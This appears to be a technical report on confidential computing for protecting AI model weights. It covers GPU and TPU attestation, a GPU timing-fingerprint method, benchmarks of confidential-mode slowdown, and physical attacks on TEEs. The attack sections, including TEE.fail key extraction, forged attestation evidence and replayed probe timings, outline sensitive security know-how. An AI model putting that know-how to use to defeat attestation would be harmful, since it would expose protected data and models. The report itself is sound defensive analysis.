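AMD promises "continuous attestation at every layer" on its product page *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*. That is a lot to promise for what the page calls a reference design rather than a product for sale. Other manufacturers will build the racks and probably add their own firmware, and someone will have to publish reference values for that firmware too. AMD's launch statement (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links but not attestation.

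Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reported that the first racks would ship in the same quarter as the launch. It is unconfirmed whether any cloud rents them with the TEE enabled and gives customers evidence they can check.

### Google's TPUs

Google has built some of the same parts into its own AI chips. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a set of slides on Google's seventh-generation TPU, calls confidential computing a key requirement for internal and cloud customers. The chip has an integrated root of trust that supports secure boot and controls debugging. It also supports a PCIe mailbox for messages between a host and a device, and a second PCIe feature that uses the mailbox to request the device's certificates and measurements. The slides don't specify which measurements a TPU returns or whose key signs them.

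Google does attest TPU machines for Private AI Compute, its service for phone features. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with no command-line access, which Google considers comparable to a typical TEE. The check works like this:

1. A TPU machine produces evidence of its software, from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system. The evidence depends on Titan, Google's security chip.
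2. Google's internal service compares the evidence with Google's internal reference values.
3. If the evidence passes, the service gives the machine a credential.
4. Other servers in the system refuse to connect to a machine without one.

The user's phone checks only the front-end server, which runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor. Beyond that, it relies on each server having checked the next. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs and said in November 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

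These checks can stop an altered server from joining the system and can hinder a rogue employee. But they are *operator integrity checks*: Google runs the machines, holds the reference values and decides what passes. A customer worried about Google itself learns only that the servers passed Google's checks. Customer-verifiable attestation lets customers examine the evidence and decide for themselves.

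Google Cloud customers can't attach a TPU to a confidential VM. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced confidential accelerators for Google Cloud in June, and all of them are NVIDIA GPUs. Google (2026) has also announced two newer TPUs for cloud customers, the 8t and 8i, but the Ironwood slides don't show what those will support.

Even if Google gave customers attestation evidence for its TPUs, it would both sign the evidence and run the chips. With an AMD or NVIDIA GPU in another company's data centre, those roles are at least separate. Scale would also be a problem, because up to 9,216 Ironwood chips can address each other's memory directly. A customer would need evidence about every chip in its job and about the optical switches that determine which chips are in the job.

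| | AMD MI350 series | AMD MI455X | Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | DICE, "platform-level" | DICE, for each device | Root of trust in the chip (Ironwood); its keys are undocumented |
| Signed measurements | Attestation listed; contents undocumented | Attestation listed; contents undocumented | Hardware support in Ironwood; contents undocumented |
| Protection from the host | No TEE mentioned | TEE with Trusted I/O | "Hardened" platform in Google's own service |
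| Who can verify | Undocumented | The customer's VM in principle; reference values undocumented | Google |
| Status | GPU on sale; customer attestation unconfirmed | GPU launched July 2026; customer attestation unconfirmed | TPUs offered to cloud customers; attestation used only inside Google |

The table leaves out Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, but that doesn't mean they lack these features. A customer would have to ask their makers the same questions. Amazon, like Google, both makes and runs its chip, so a customer relying on evidence signed by its Nitro platform would still have to trust Amazon.

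### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Some GPUs offer a tenant no signed evidence. For these, Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, propose measuring the chip instead. Their method needs no administrator rights and no key from the manufacturer. It aims to show whether a rented GPU is still the same chip as before, whether it is the type the tenant is billed for, and roughly where it is.

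A large GPU has dozens of processing blocks called *streaming multiprocessors*, or SMs, spread over the chip. An SM close to a given part of the memory system gets its data slightly sooner than one farther away. The probe, a small CUDA program, turns these differences into a map:

1. It puts one group of threads on each SM and reads the SM's physical number.
2. The SMs take turns, so that they don't slow each other down during the measurement.
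3. Each SM makes a series of memory reads in which every address depends on the previous result. The GPU therefore can't overlap the reads and hide the delay.
4. The probe skips the SM's private cache and records the average delay in clock cycles.

The result is a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each memory location. A tenant records this table as a fingerprint at the start of the rental and compares later fingerprints with it.

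Alpay and Alpay rented five NVIDIA GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. They tested stability mainly on the RTX 5090, which they kept at full load for six hours while taking 358 fingerprints. The typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, about 0.025% of the average, and every map correlated above 0.9997 with the first. On the RTX PRO 6000, filling 60, 80 or 90 GiB of memory made little difference.

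The fingerprint survived six hours of heavy use on one card. The test doesn't show whether it would also survive restarts, driver updates and ageing, which a company renting a GPU for three months would want to know.

The separation result is much weaker than it looks because it compares only two chips, and they are different products. The researchers took the delays from all 358 SMs on one RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000, removed differences in overall speed, and assigned each SM to the chip whose other SMs it most resembled. Every assignment was correct, but a tenant could tell these two chips apart just by counting SMs, since the RTX 5090 has 170 and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188.

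A provider that quietly moves a job would usually move it to another GPU of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay don't test whether their probe would detect this. They acknowledge the gap and rely on earlier research into fingerprinting GPUs of the same model. That research makes detection plausible, but it doesn't show how often this probe would confuse two RTX 5090s in a data centre with thousands of them.

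#### Checking the type of chip

To identify the type, the probe bypasses the caches and reads 64 places spread over most of the GPU's memory. Software then checks whether the SMs divide naturally into two groups. If the chip has two halves, SMs in one half should quickly reach the memory that SMs in the other half reach slowly, which gives a negative correlation between the groups.

| GPU | Division of the SMs | Correlation between the groups | Extra delay for crossing |
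|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | None found | 0.00 | – |
| H200 | 66 and 66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 74 and 74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

These results match the chips' known designs. The V100 has a single shared cache, the H200 has a cache in two parts, and the B200 is made of two pieces of silicon joined together. The B200's 30-cycle delay is more than 300 times the variation on the RTX 5090, although the variation on a B200 would have been a better comparison.

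This looks like the most useful of the three tests for an ordinary customer. A reseller that charges for a B200 and supplies a V100 would have trouble passing it by changing the model name in software. It may be harder to tell apart closely related models, such as the H100 and H200, which share the same basic design. The researchers also had only one chip of each type they tested.

### Locating a GPU by network delay

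No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply has to come from somewhere near. If a computer at a known place measures a round-trip time t, the machine that replied is within

r = ½ × t × ⅔c

where c is the speed of light and ⅔c is roughly the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the radius. With measurements from several places, the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

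In a first test, on a machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Sofia or Reykjavik. To choose between those two, the researchers had to use the fact that the network operator was a Bulgarian company.

For the B200, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published locations. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its delay was physically impossible for its registered position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of it. The V100 was farther from any device, so the researchers could only place it within 270 km of its claimed site.

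A host can easily delay its replies, but it can't make them arrive faster than light allows. A short delay is therefore good evidence that the machine that replied is nearby, but a long delay doesn't prove that it is far away. Policy proposals would use delay measurements to check whether export-controlled chips are in approved countries. The measurements could also support defences against physical attack. Both uses need trustworthy measuring devices close to the site.

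### What a dishonest host could do

Alpay and Alpay first consider a provider that might swap the GPU, move the job or lie about its location. They later claim the checks work only for "cooperative hosts", since a host can cut the power or refuse to run the probe.

A host might also fake the answers. The method packs the measurements into a certificate made of hashes, with no signature from the chip. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the summary since it was created, but not that the numbers came from a GPU. The host controls the computer that runs the probe, so it could recognise the probe and return timings it had recorded earlier. The researchers didn't test this attack, and their published formula for the certificate doesn't include a verifier's nonce. A confidential VM could protect the probe from the host, but a customer who has one with a confidential GPU already has better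 evidence.

The location test has a similar weakness. A computer in the approved data centre could answer the network measurements while the GPU sits in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this because the stand-in can't reproduce the original chip's map. But the B200's network test timed replies from an open port on the machine, without involving the GPU. A full scan of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds. If the GPU had to finish one before replying, the circle of possible locations would have a radius of 250,000 km, several times the Earth's circumference. Hashing the two results together shows only that someone combined them, not that the GPU was at the measured location.

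The fingerprint also provides no evidence about firmware or software. A GPU with malicious firmware could have the same pattern of delays as a clean one, and the method doesn't stop the host from reading the GPU's memory. Our company couldn't send its weights to a machine based on this fingerprint. A customer with less at stake could still use the probe to catch careless resellers and honest mistakes, such as a job that restarted on the wrong type of GPU.

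### Earlier software-only schemes

Researchers have also tried to check a GPU's software without a key in the chip. SAGE, a 2023 system from ETH Zurich and KAUST for NVIDIA's A100, makes the GPU compute a checksum of its own code using a random challenge. The checksum program keeps the whole GPU busy, so the extra instructions that altered code needs to hide the change should delay the response. Pioneer used the same idea for CPUs in 2005.

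The check depends on knowing exactly which hardware is being timed, and on nobody having a faster method or machine for computing the checksum. Internet delays would hide the small timing differences, so SAGE runs its verifier in an Intel TEE on the same server. The customer then has to trust Intel's hardware instead of NVIDIA's. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) found a similar dependence in most GPU TEE designs, which use a TEE on the CPU to protect the GPU's driver.

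Another approach is to check the GPU's results. Alpay and Alpay cite a 2025 scheme by Boniardi and colleagues that does this with recomputation and performance profiling. Whoever repeats a computation needs suitable hardware and access to the inputs, so recomputation doesn't help a company that is trying to keep its model secret.

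## What confidential mode costs in speed and operation

Attestation takes little time. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up that adds no delay to later requests. But the VM and the GPU have to encrypt their traffic for as long as the workload runs, or the host could read the weights after attestation succeeds. Most of the slowdown comes from this protection and from the way it disrupts software that wasn't written for it.

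The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, once with TDX and confidential mode on and once with both off. Inference (running a finished model) lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput when well configured, and 30 to 40% in some stock configurations. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer. Both researchers work for Confidential AI, which benefits if customers think the slowdown is small, but paired runs on the same hardware are better evidence than comparisons between different machines.

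### A fixed cost for each command

A CPU directs a GPU by sending it *kernels*, small programs that each do one piece of a calculation and are unrelated to an operating system's kernel. In confidential mode, the CPU submits each kernel through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small probe to time these submissions without running any AI software. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each submission, raising the time from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7.

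That sounds harmless, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step needs many kernels. The probe imitates a model with 36 layers and five matrix multiplications in each, which comes to about 181 submissions per step. The expected extra time is

181 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step.

The probe then ran the step in two ways. A *CUDA graph* records a sequence of kernels once, so the CPU can replay them with a single command.

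| How the CPU submits the step | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.4 times |
| Whole step in one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both rows, so the slowdown comes almost entirely from submitting the work. The formula is only a rough guide, accounting for about 60% of the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added in the first row. The overhead per submission can also be higher than 12 microseconds. The researchers measured about 31 microseconds with all eight GPUs in confidential mode.

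Real software falls between the two rows. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, splits its graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step. With a small model and eight requests at a time, its throughput fell by a third in confidential mode, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Each step took 2.28 milliseconds longer, close to the 2.22 milliseconds the formula gives for 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each. Since the added time per step is fixed, it matters less when the GPU serves more requests in each step. Asad and Grunseid expect it to fall from 50% of a step to about 15% at the batch sizes used in production.

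SGLang, another serving program, slows down for a different reason. It normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy blocks everything else and the GPU has to wait. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 39%, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

A patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread. With this patch and full CUDA graphs, confidential mode slowed a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU by at most 0.6% at loads from 1 to 32 requests, although the slowdown reached 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of input and output length. In June 2026 the patch wasn't yet standard in the main serving programs, so a customer who installs the current release may well see the larger slowdown that occurs without it.

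### A cost that grows with traffic between GPUs

When a model is spread over several Blackwell GPUs, NVLink encryption also slows the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% less bandwidth for ordinary copies and 18% less when the GPU's cores moved the data themselves, although a reply to a developer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* said that performance "will not degrade". Small writes took about four times as long. For operations in which all the GPUs combine their results, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s (16%) in one test and from 149 to 130 GB/s (13%) in another, though their paper gives the loss as 10%.

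How much a customer notices the slowdown depends on how long the GPUs spend exchanging data. In the main test, which used the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7, confidential mode slowed the model by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight, so using more GPUs than the model needs adds encrypted traffic but little throughput.

The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, so confidential mode slows short answers more. The loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. These figures come from single runs with about two percentage points of noise, which is probably why the 1% is below the 3% from repeated runs at the same setting.

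The way a customer divides the model also affects the loss. *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer's calculation among several GPUs, which have to combine their results at every layer. In a test that used it, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a test that didn't use it for the attention layers, the loss shrank from 11% to 2%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the difference to tensor parallelism, which fits the results, but the two tests also used different models and different numbers of GPUs.

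Training involves exchanging much more data. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer, rising from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and a step for a second model took 11% longer. At those rates, a 30-day run would take 33 or 34 days. The headline range of 10 to 13% leaves out a third test, in which the 41-billion-parameter model used FP8, a lower-precision number format, and took 24% longer. On this server, FP8 was slightly slower than the 16-bit format even with confidential mode off, so our company could avoid FP8 without slowing training for a model like this one.

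### Why published figures range from 1% to 63%

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs and published the results under a headline of "98% of performance". Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% over 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Throughput reached 98% in only two of them, and the unweighted average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, which users notice most, but the table doesn't include it. The test used patched versions of SGLang and a related library, so, like the best B200 results, it shows what a carefully tuned system can do.

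Losses are larger on a machine that customers can rent. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested Google Cloud's H100 machine for Mozilla Anonym. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divided the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. Measured against the ordinary machine, as in the other studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

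Slowdowns near full load can be worse than the average. When Wang and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests to the larger of their two models, it produced its first token after 2.9 seconds on the ordinary machine and 20.8 seconds on the confidential one, which had reached its limit and was queuing requests. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic.

Tests under light load can understate how much confidential mode slows a workload. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports a throughput difference of under 3% on an H100, but the test sent only one request a second, so the GPU had spare capacity. In the same study, the first token took 40% longer to arrive.

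| Test | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion parameters, 32 requests | 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, stock SGLang | One B200 | 8 billion, 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA, tuned | B300s | 397 billion, 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion, fixed request rate | 15–17.5% |
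| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion, batches of 1–64 | 35–63% |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | One H100 | 8 billion, one request a second | Under 3% |

The H200 losses were largest with the smallest batches, as expected if each command adds a fixed overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a separate study, also identifies encrypted transfers and slower kernel launches as the main sources of overhead on the H100.

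A service that fills 100 ordinary GPUs would need about 103 in confidential mode if the throughput loss is 3%, 121 if it is 17.5% and 164 if it is 39%. When our company is quoted a figure for this loss, it should therefore ask which software version was tested and at what load.

### Loading the model and leaving the server

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s over the encrypted link between the CPU and each GPU. One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads doesn't make it faster. Elsewhere in the paper they give 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection, and they don't explain the discrepancy. They did not measure attestation time, start-up or traffic between servers.

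If our company divides its 500 GB model evenly among eight GPUs and loads them in parallel, each GPU receives 62.5 GB. Loading takes about 6 seconds at 10 GB/s or 18 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, compared with just over one second without confidential mode. The delay is negligible for a service that loads a model once, but it recurs with every swap in a service that keeps changing models.

Training across servers uses the same slow link at every step, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between the GPU and the network card. If a GPU sends 10 GB of results to a GPU in another server, the data would take about one second to leave the sending GPU and another to enter the receiving GPU, unless the software overlaps the two transfers. Without protection, each transfer would take about 0.2 seconds at the CPU link's normal speed. No published measurement of a whole training job on this route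 appears to exist.

The nearest evidence is Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so they wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for one version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In each exchange among n GPUs, a GPU encrypts or decrypts 4(n − 1) times. This model made 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs that came to

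4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations.

Sending the data in fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown to about a factor of three. The 10 to 13% figure shows that Blackwell's built-in encryption has made these numbers obsolete within a server. But Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck once a job spans several servers, and Blackwell's NVLink hardware doesn't help there, so our company shouldn't assume that 10 to 13% would hold for a cluster.

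### Start-up and verification time

Researchers have timed parts of the start-up separately, on different machines:

| Step | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting CPU and GPU, with the verifier on the same host | 1.16 s | TDX, H200 |
| Attesting CPU and GPU, with a service reached over HTTPS | 8.3 s | SEV-SNP, H100 |
| Attesting the AI model | 15.6 s | SEV-SNP, H100 |
| Booting a confidential VM | About 18 s, against 6.5 s for an ordinary VM | SEV-SNP |
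| Rebooting until a model can serve requests | About 90 s | TDX, no GPU |

The 1.16 seconds, from Schambach and colleagues, is close to a best case because Intel's certificates were already cached locally and the test skipped one check of the CPU quote, along with any GPU measurements that the verifier didn't recognise. The next three rows come from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, which notes that caching reports could remove much of the attestation delay. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier work in which CPU attestation typically took under 10 milliseconds, while booting took up to 231% longer on SEV-SNP and 394% longer on TDX.

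The last row is from *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). Once the VM in that study had its key, it took another 9 to 29 seconds to prepare models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Booting and loading can therefore take much longer than checking the evidence. These delays don't matter to a training job that runs for weeks, but a service that adds machines when traffic rises has to start them earlier.

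Repeating attestation takes little time. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose machines repeat it about every 72 minutes. Even if all work stopped for 8.3 seconds each time, they would lose about 0.2% of their working time.

### Debugging without the usual tools

Engineers normally find slow code with a profiler, which records what the GPU does and when. NVIDIA turns off GPU tracing in confidential mode because the records could leak protected data. CUDA's event timers are also unreliable, and NVIDIA advises against using them. Asad and Grunseid found that the timers can return negative durations. Engineers can still trace activity on the CPU and measure total throughput.

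The missing timers can also slow a program down. Some libraries try several versions of a kernel at start-up and keep the fastest, so a bad timer can make them pick a slower one. The patches for confidential mode use a different clock on the GPU.

NVIDIA provides a developer mode with the tools switched on, but says that a GPU in this mode fails attestation. Our company could use it with a test model, but our key broker should never release the real model's key to such a machine. A fault that appears only with the real model would therefore be hard to trace.

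Earlier programs can also distort benchmarks by leaving a confidential GPU in a bad state in which it appears fully used but runs slowly. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%, and they rebooted before every later run.

### Versions and online services

Confidential mode works only with certain combinations of software. NVIDIA's first general release for confidential containers requires Ubuntu 25.10 on the host, Linux 6.17 or later, and a patched version of QEMU, the program that runs the VMs. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later for faster encryption.

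Confidential mode doesn't support CUDA's compatibility features, which let a program built for one CUDA version run with a driver from another. A driver update may therefore force our company to rebuild its program and approve a new reference value. Confidential mode also doesn't support MIG or MPS, NVIDIA's two features for sharing a GPU among several programs, so a small job may leave much of an expensive GPU idle.

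Verification normally depends on NVIDIA's online services, even with the local verifier, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. An outage of those services can delay machines that restart, but it doesn't stop a model that is already running, because the model already has its key. NVIDIA discourages running the local verifier as a standalone program in production and recommends calling it through NVIDIA's software kit.

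NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost for sites without an internet connection (*Customer-Managed Attestation*). It keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

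## The trust attestation places in the chip, its maker and its location

A customer can measure how much confidential mode slows a model. The assumptions behind a passed check are harder to test, because evidence produced after one of them has failed can look exactly like good evidence. When our company's verifier accepts a server, it relies on five:

| Assumption | Who could break it | Would the verifier notice? |
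|---|---|---|
| The signing keys stay secret | Someone with physical access to the server; the maker, if it keeps copies | Not until somebody discovers the leak and revokes the key |
| The maker certifies only genuine chips | The maker, an insider there, or a government that can compel it | No |
| The firmware is sound | Anyone who knows of a flaw and has the access it requires | Only if the flaw is known and the verifier requires the fix |
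| Memory protection holds | Someone with physical access; to a lesser extent, software on the host | No, because evidence reports settings and not attacks |
| Nobody hostile can touch the machine | The provider, its technicians, or whoever handled the server earlier | No, because standard evidence doesn't include a location |

### What the maker could forge

CENSUS found that Intel could re-sign altered evidence. Intel also runs the registration and certificate services for its server TEEs, according to its *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the GPUs' identity keys. But whoever controls a maker's root key can certify a new key pair that exists only in a file on a laptop, and the certificate chain would be valid. A verifier could catch the fake chip only if it kept a list of real chips and the forger used an identifier that wasn't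 on it.

A chip maker would risk its whole business by misusing its keys against one customer, so a legal order is the likelier danger. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a government could compel both the cloud provider and the chip maker to cooperate, and forbid them to tell the customer. The essay calls its claim about the chip maker's keys speculative. Its main example is the US national security letter, which is a demand for records and probably could not be used to obtain a signing key. A customer should still find out which governments have power over its provider and its chip maker.

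Spreading the work over several providers in different countries helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of ten providers has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If all ten hold the key to our company's model, the chance that at least one leaks it is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If all ten instead run the same calculation and the company compares their answers, a false answer goes unnoticed only if all ten are compromised, which has a probability of 10^-20. Using more providers therefore makes the results more reliable, but it also makes secrets more likely to leak.

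### Flaws that an update can fix

Firmware flaws are the easiest of these failures to recover from, because the maker can release a new version and the verifier can require it. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the processor's internal instructions, so malicious microcode could load under SEV-SNP. AMD has since released updates. The BadAML attack, also from 2025, let a hostile host reach a confidential VM's private memory through ACPI tables, which also caused problems in Meta's system. If the firmware measures the tables, a verifier can detect changes to them.

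AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor, which signs AMD's attestation evidence. AMD considers such attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but it patched this flaw. Fixes for its main server processors came out in November and December 2025, at least eight months before the public notice. On one processor series, the fix left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier can't distinguish patched machines from vulnerable ones by requiring a minimum bootloader version. It has to check a separate bit in the evidence that shows whether the fix is present.

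Other weaknesses won't get a patch. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which host software, without physical access, traced which parts of memory an Intel confidential VM was using. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers similar leaks on SEV-SNP through features that manage shared processor resources. AMD classes both kinds of leak as out of scope and advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets.

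### TEE.fail

An attack published in October 2025 broke the first assumption on fully updated machines. In *TEE.fail*, a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they extracted signing keys from Intel servers using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel gave these servers the status "UpToDate", the best a machine can have.

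A stolen key let the researchers sign any TDX evidence they liked. They ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The researchers didn't need to steal a key from a GPU, because the CPU's evidence ties a GPU to a confidential VM. If our company had been the customer, its broker would have found valid signatures, a correct nonce and approved measurements, and would have released the model's key to a machine whose operator could read everything.

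The result for AMD is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key belonging to software inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Someone with physical access can therefore get at the VM's secrets, but the poster doesn't report the theft of AMD's attestation keys. Unmitigated Risk overstates the published result by listing attestation keys from both makers as stolen.

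Better protection for the attestation keys wouldn't be enough on Intel hardware either. In another test, the researchers took an application's key directly from a TEE and used it to obtain the master key shared by all machines in Secret, a blockchain network. A cluster has the same weakness if every server holds the key to the same model.

According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A server's operator already has that control. The attack takes three minutes according to the news report and 15 according to the Ritual essay. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. The attack affects servers with Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel told the researchers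 that a microcode update can't change how these processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

Two attacks disclosed weeks earlier worked on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap used physical access and similarly cheap equipment to extract signing keys for SGX, Intel's older TEE for single applications. There is no patch for it. Battering RAM broke the protection of both SGX and SEV-SNP. It needs limited physical access and a device costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. AMD plans no fix for it, and Intel suggests a stronger memory setting that only its newer processors have.

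### Why the makers call this out of scope

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against people with physical access and doesn't stop them from altering memory or restoring old contents. It notes that it published these limits in 2021, and it issued no vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigation. Arm took the same position when the Battering RAM team contacted it, according to Red Hot Cyber.

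This is a reasonable position for a customer who trusts the cloud provider as an organisation. Large providers' data centres have guards, biometric checks and cameras. An attacker would have to bring equipment in, attach it to a running server and get away with the data, probably with help from several people. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues add in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. Such a customer mostly fears hackers, other tenants and remote administrators, and a TEE is useful against all of them.

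The position doesn't fit a customer who suspects the operator. The operator owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server out of service for 15 minutes on the pretext of maintenance. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. Intel and AMD don't promise this in their documents, but many customers believe they are buying it. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in blockchain networks, where people use TEEs to avoid trusting operators, even though operators must keep the hardware physically secure. A government using attestation to check a rival's data centre would be the clearest case of the problem.

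Our company is somewhere between the two. Attestation makes it much harder for a rogue administrator to copy the weights, but it can't stop the provider itself from deciding to copy them. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the Ritual essay, thinks that removing the host from the trusted parties was the wrong goal and that the real purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. With today's hardware, that claim is easier to defend than the promise that nobody has to trust the operator.

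The networks hit by these attacks seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them afterwards.

### Stronger encryption or more memory

SGX on Intel's older consumer processors protected memory more strongly than current servers do. It varied the encryption with each write to memory, so the same data didn't produce the same encrypted bytes twice. On current servers, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes while the key stays the same, so someone who can observe the memory can learn about the data from repeated values.

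Intel made the change to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues put the limit at 512 MB for the older design and 1 TB for the newer one. A 500 GB model would be about a thousand times larger than the older design's limit.

The stronger design needs extra data for every block of memory: a counter that changes with each write, and a check value that reveals tampering. As an illustration, suppose each takes 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data. Protecting 1 TB would then take

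1 TB × 16/64 = 256 GB

of additional memory, before counting whatever protects the counters themselves. The processor would also have to fetch and check this data as it worked. Intel has discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*.

Newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds integrity checks. Intel says the mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter how memory behaves. Intel doesn't offer it as a remedy for TEE.fail, which works by observing memory traffic.

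### Revoking a stolen key

Revocation works well once someone knows which key has leaked. But an attacker who extracts a key from a server they own has no reason to report it, and the maker can't tell signatures made with the stolen key from the chip's own. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't help either, since TEE.fail succeeded on machines that had it.

After a known compromise, the owner of an Intel server can give the machine a new identity with a factory reset. But the copied key still exists, and its certificate stays valid until Intel revokes it or the verifier stops accepting the old identity. Every secret the machine had received would also have to be replaced.

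### Vouching for particular machines

The maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from, so a forger who takes a key from a server in a garage can't use it to impersonate a particular server in a data centre. To catch the substitution, the verifier needs a list of acceptable chips, or a signed statement from someone who knows where the chips are.

Google now publishes a registry of its legitimate TDX machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer takes the processor's identifier from the certificate in the quote and looks it up. The record gives the machine's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also puts the project, zone and VM number into the quote, so a customer can detect a quote from someone else's VM. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software.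 The registry fills part of the gap that the Contrast flaw exposed, at least for Intel processors on one cloud.

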